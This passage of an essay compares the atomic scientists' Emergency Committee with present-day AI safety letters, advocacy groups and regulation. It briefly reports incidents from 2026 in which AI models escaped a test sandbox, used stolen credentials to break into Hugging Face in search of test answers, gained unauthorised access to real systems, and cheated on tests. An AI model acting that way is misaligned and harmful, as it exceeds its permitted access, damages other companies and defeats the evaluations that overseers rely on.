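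The deadlock therefore probably contributed to the committee's end by causing the disagreement Oram described. It removed the one proposal that all the trustees had supported, and they could not agree on another.

### Anti-communist pressure

Pressure on the movement began before the Emergency Committee had held its first proper meeting. Some leaders of the Federation of American Scientists thought the writings of Daniel Melcher, who ran the National Committee on Atomic Information, followed the communist line. On 26 July 1946 two people from the Federation took their worries to the Attorney General, and two days later Melcher lost his job. The stated reason was that the National Committee wanted someone better known. Thirteen of its fourteen staff resigned.

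Condon's resignation from the committee that August may have been connected to Melcher's dismissal. His final letter to Einstein cited his government post, but in one of two earlier letters he wrote that he did not want to approve or disapprove of the dismissal.

Condon then became a target himself. On 1 March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated alleged communists, called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Its report relied on innuendo about his associates and on his pending security clearance, which a backlog had delayed. The trustees publicly defended him with a dinner in New York on 12 April, the same day as their policy statement. The dinner's sponsors included the mathematician Hermann Weyl and the astronomer Harlow Shapley. Condon received his clearance in July, but he remained under suspicion for years, which eventually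 drove him out of government.

Given the timing, this pressure could have contributed to the halt. The historian Jessica Wang, using declassified FBI files, has shown that informers reported on the scientists' movement and that its leaders policed their own members in response. Many younger scientists needed a security clearance to work at all. In October 1947 the trustees were considering spending about $900 to send a delegation to the Atomic Energy Commission about its clearance procedures.

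Still, the board hosted a public dinner for an accused man, so it had not been frightened into silence. Oram does not mention the accusations among his reasons, though as a fundraiser he might have left them out of a memo. The pressure may have done more harm indirectly, by making it riskier for trustees to sign anything that sounded friendly to Moscow. It also weakened the organisations that would have had to carry on the work without the committee.

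### From dormancy to dissolution

After the halt, the committee told its supporters it was going dormant and encouraged them to give to the *Bulletin*. Without the committee's grants, the Association of Scientists for Atomic Education soon disbanded. The *Bulletin* did better, with a new board of sponsors chaired by Oppenheimer. Urey was vice-chairman, and the members included Einstein, Bethe and Condon. The magazine could print their different opinions, whereas the committee had needed its trustees to agree on a position.

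The agenda for a trustees' meeting in 1949 included a report on the suspension of activities and Morse's offer to resign. That October, Urey's secretary was still answering a letter about the tax status of gifts.

The last disagreement was about what to do with the remaining funds. Einstein wrote to Brown about this on 12 June 1951, in a letter later printed in *Einstein on Peace*. He said the committee's purpose had been to help achieve lasting international security. In his view, the *Bulletin* had once shared that aim but had become a publication of "neutral information". He thought the United World Federalists, an American group that campaigned for world government, came closest to what the committee had wanted. But he preferred Szilard's suggestion of giving the money to the Quakers, who had shown over many years that they cared about people in every country.

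The other trustees did not accept this, and the *Bulletin* received the money. Einstein was right that he and several colleagues had wanted to do much more than inform the public. But the *Bulletin* was the safer choice, because the committee's legal purpose was educational and donors had given to an educational fund.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

Several trustees later found other ways to work together. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a statement on the danger of nuclear war, which became known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, and sent it to Einstein. The two had disagreed in 1947 about whether to act jointly, but this time Einstein agreed to sign. Russell received his letter of acceptance just after learning that Einstein had died. Pauling and Muller, who had taken opposite sides over the April 1948 statement, both signed the manifesto.

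The manifesto called for a conference of scientists, and the first one met in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, the town that gave the Pugwash Conferences their name. Szilard, Weisskopf and Muller attended, along with scientists from the Soviet Union. By September 1958 a meeting in Austria had drawn seventy participants from twenty countries, and the organisers tried to balance the membership politically and nationally.

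The scientists at the first conference acknowledged that their political opinions were as diverse as other people's, and that this made it hard to agree on a statement about controversial matters. They used the discussions to work out where they agreed and differed. They could do this because the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first conferences, so they did not need a common position to attract thousands of small donations.

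## How do AI pioneers' statements and advocacy groups compare with the committee?

No AI organisation does everything the committee did. The committee's trustees signed public statements, used their reputations to raise money and voted on who should receive it. In AI, famous researchers sign open letters, while advocacy groups with paid staff organise many of those letters, raise funds and lobby.

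### The statements of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the first of the major letters in March 2023. The signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, signed it, as did Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, but none of the leading laboratories paused.

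Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signers included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement committed signers to no particular action, which must have made it easier for company heads to sign.

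That autumn President Biden issued an order requiring some transparency from AI developers, and Britain set up an institute to test their models. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* treats both as successes for safety advocates working inside government, but doesn't mention the sentence. President Trump later rescinded Biden's order.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety newsletter, the ban would stay until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed by November. Fortune (2025) names Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the businessman Richard Branson among the signers. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin,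 2026) also lists Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. SiliconANGLE (2025) found that two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. No government has adopted the ban.

### The statements of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment to look for the answers to the test they were taking. They found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. About a week later, Anthropic announced that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

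*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July by employees of the leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Its 1,171 signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites a policy expert who had talked to many of the signers and said they didn't want a pause.

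In September, Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic published a paper on the same danger. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they urged governments to act and warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion" of runaway improvement.

About 400 scientists from 34 countries published another letter on 13 October, calling for an international body to set containment standards for models able to carry out cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents (Reuters, 2026, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*). They also wanted developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first. Six companies had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures a month earlier, but the scientists thought voluntary promises were not enough.

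Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, points out that Canada's AI minister had suggested a similar board. That was about two weeks before the letter appeared, so the letter cannot have prompted the idea.

### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Bengio come closest to playing Einstein's role. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, and won a Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, has chaired an international scientific report on AI safety and founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI.

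Bengio and Hinton have signed so many letters that BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* introduced the superintelligence letter as "yet another". Unlike Einstein, neither chairs a board of fellow pioneers that funds public campaigning.

### The groups and their money

Four groups show the range of methods.

- **Future of Life Institute.** It organises letters, makes grants and publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety. Its best-known gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave it cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million at the time.
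- **Center for AI Safety.** It does technical research and runs a computing cluster as well as campaigning. In 2022 and 2023 it received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. This autumn it is delivering signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels for Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign led by online video creators that calls for a global slowdown through international agreements.
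- **ControlAI.** This London group lobbies legislators directly. By the end of 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- **PauseAI.** It holds street protests, which are often very small, and does not let members break the law. Its American branch accepts anyone who agrees with its proposed solutions, whatever their reason for worrying about AI.

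The first three have relied on a few very rich donors, whereas the committee had at least 15,000, most of them small. The committee's half-million dollars would be worth roughly $7 million today, so even a fraction of Buterin's gift would have paid for its whole campaign many times over. Once the committee's trustees no longer agreed on what to say, their fundraiser had nothing to put in the next appeal. A group with a large endowment can get through a year with nothing new to announce, but it has less reason to find out whether ordinary people share its views.

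The Future of Life Institute published a poll of public opinion alongside the superintelligence letter, and respondents generally agreed with the letter's call. The result deserves some caution because the institute was campaigning on the issue, but the committee had spent almost nothing on finding out what the public thought.

AI campaigners also face a well-funded, organised opponent. In August 2025 a network of political funds called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI development and oppose those who don't. According to Transformer, its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee had many critics, but in 1946 there was hardly an atomic industry to fund such a campaign.

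### Who employs the people giving the warning?

Most of the trustees were professors by the time they campaigned, and none of them ran a company that was building bombs for sale.

Amodei runs one of the companies building the technology he warns about, and the signers of the 2026 employees' statement work at such companies. The signers know what the unreleased systems can do, which gives their statement a kind of authority the committee lacked, but they also have a commercial interest in whether development slows. They say that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals, so they want rules that bind everyone. This is a real problem, and the committee's trustees said something similar about nations, but the argument also suits a company that wants to keep building in the meantime.

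The science writer Philip Ball says in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story on the public. An organiser for PauseAI's American branch also distrusts the industry, but he thinks the danger is real and that campaigners are wrong to treat some of the companies as "good guys".

Ball's explanation works better for chief executives than for people who have given up jobs. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment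 science, which is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Such statements seem unlikely to help sell Anthropic's products, but they don't make the forecast true, since sincere people can share a mistake.

### Has the danger been demonstrated?

When the committee began work, people already knew what an atomic bomb did to a city. Nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control or kill people on a comparable scale, so the warning that AI could cause human extinction is still a forecast.

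The Hugging Face break-in narrowed this gap a little. It showed that a model could leave a test environment and attack a real company in pursuit of a trivial goal, which campaigners could previously describe only as a possibility. It did not show that a model could resist being switched off, and Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself. LeCun, who did not sign the October 2026 letter, argues that such incidents are mainly engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. Even if he is right about these incidents, his argument could fail for later, more capable systems.

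The sociologist Yashwant Singh draws the contrast more sharply in *AI Has Its Einstein Moment. It’s Missing Everything That Came After*. He argues that Hiroshima created the conditions for arms control because nobody could deny it, while AI's harms will be gradual and easy to excuse. But the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came eighteen years after Hiroshima, and the trustees' warnings about where an arms race would lead were forecasts, like today's warnings about AI.

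### How far do the experts agree?

The trustees could publish technical claims in the name of all scientists with little risk of contradiction, because no serious physicist thought the weapon was harmless. Their colleagues did argue about policy and how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb.

AI researchers disagree about the danger. Of the three who shared the 2018 Turing Award, two think AI could cause human extinction and the third thinks this fear is misplaced. A government that wants to do nothing can therefore find a distinguished scientist who supports it. The disagreement also affects the October 2025 proposal, because its signers would lift the ban only when there was broad scientific consensus on safety. If researchers remain as divided as they are now, the ban would never end, and somebody would have to decide how many researchers could disagree before it no longer counted as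 a consensus.

### What are they asking for?

The committee moved from international control to world government as its first proposal failed. AI pioneers also escalated at first, from a six-month pause to a ban, but many of them then signed the October 2026 letter, which asks for containment standards and a public record of accidents. These requests are more limited than anything the committee proposed, because they would require companies to admit their failures but would not require any state to give up its AI systems.

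The larger requests run into the old problem of checking whether others comply. The planners of 1946 could at least build their scheme around uranium mines and large plants. *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledges that the tools for controlling the pace of AI do not exist, and calls for a government to help create them. Advanced chips are the nearest thing to uranium, because few companies can make them. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and once someone releases a trained model, others can copy it without the chips that trained it.

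### How do they handle disagreement?

An open letter needs only people willing to sign that text on that day, so people could sign some letters and not others without resigning from anything. Hinton did not sign the pause letter, but he signed the one-sentence statement two months later. Amodei signed that statement in 2023 and the employees' statement in 2026, but not the call for a ban in between.

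The employees' statement took this further, with 76 personal comments published beside it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wanted the laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. An Anthropic employee thought an American-backed effort was essential to the liberties of the free world. The four names missing from the committee's statement of April 1948 showed a split because that statement spoke for a standing board, whereas a name missing from an open letter may only mean that the person was never asked.

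The advocacy groups need continuing agreement only from their own staff and directors, who joined because they already shared a position. When they want wider support, they form coalitions around a joint statement. Signers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, as well as trade unions and religious organisations.

Under this arrangement, nobody speaks for the pioneers between letters. If a senator replied to the October 2026 letter with a worse but achievable offer, 400 people could not easily decide whether to accept it, whereas the committee could at least have called a meeting.

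### What analysts take from the nuclear case

Little of the writing that compares AI with the bomb discusses the committee. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It covers treaties, inspections, secrecy and the early attempts at international control, but does not mention the committee. Burja and Lerangis wrote about the atomic scientists in general.

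Hatz lists the main objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and people don't share a view of its risks as they did after Hiroshima. She accepts these differences but thinks the critics misunderstand the comparison's purpose. Even if the two technologies aren't alike, people can learn from a failed nuclear policy not to repeat it, and can cite a bold one to make a bold AI proposal easier to discuss.

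In a 2021 study of the Baruch Plan that Hatz reviews, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe found that the shock of the bomb led powerful people to seriously consider, for a short period from 1944 to 1951, proposals that would normally have sounded naive. Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty then eroded support for the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against drawing too much from a single case. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, conclude more narrowly from the plan that a country will not accept rules that make its rival's lead permanent. This applies directly to any pause the United States proposes while American companies are ahead.

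AI companies depend on scarce, highly skilled employees, who can put pressure on them by refusing to work or leaving. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) examines this power, which the committee's trustees no longer had. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to use AI on drone footage, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Belfield mentions nuclear scientists only briefly, for their role in the 1972 treaty on missile defence.

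Atomic scientists had this power during the war, when the army could not build the bomb without them, but hardly any used it. According to Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, Joseph Rotblat was the only one who left the project after the Nazi threat had ended. By the time the committee began, the bomb existed and the trustees had nothing comparable to withhold.

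AI researchers may not keep their advantage for long. Belfield expected universities to train more of them, which would make each one easier to replace. Automation has since emerged as a greater threat. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing most of the code added to its own systems. If AI can do most of a researcher's job, a company loses less when the researcher quits.

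Two recent opinion pieces draw opposite conclusions about the wartime scientists. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writes that they understood the danger but felt powerless to limit it, and sees today's AI scientists raising similar alarms. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues from the same history that scientists have considerable influence and therefore responsibility. Belfield's argument helps explain the difference. The wartime scientists had much more influence over whether the work went ahead than over what governments did with the result.

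Comparing AI to the bomb can also encourage the race that campaigners want to stop. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that a commission advising Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and that the US energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". An official who hears that AI is like the bomb may conclude that his country should get it first. Boyer thought the atomic scientists' warnings had much the same effect on the American public.

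### Where policy stands in December 2026

The firmest American rules for the most advanced AI are state laws.

- **California:** in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days.
- **New York:** in force from 1 January 2027. The deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).
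- **Illinois:** in force from the start of 2027. It is the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three such laws described recent incidents in which AI agents cheated on tests and hacked real companies as a "warning shot". This suggests that the incidents added to the pressure for regulation, whatever the letters contributed.

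Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, describes three major federal proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. The European Union's technology chief considers its AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary. Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that he gave no details.
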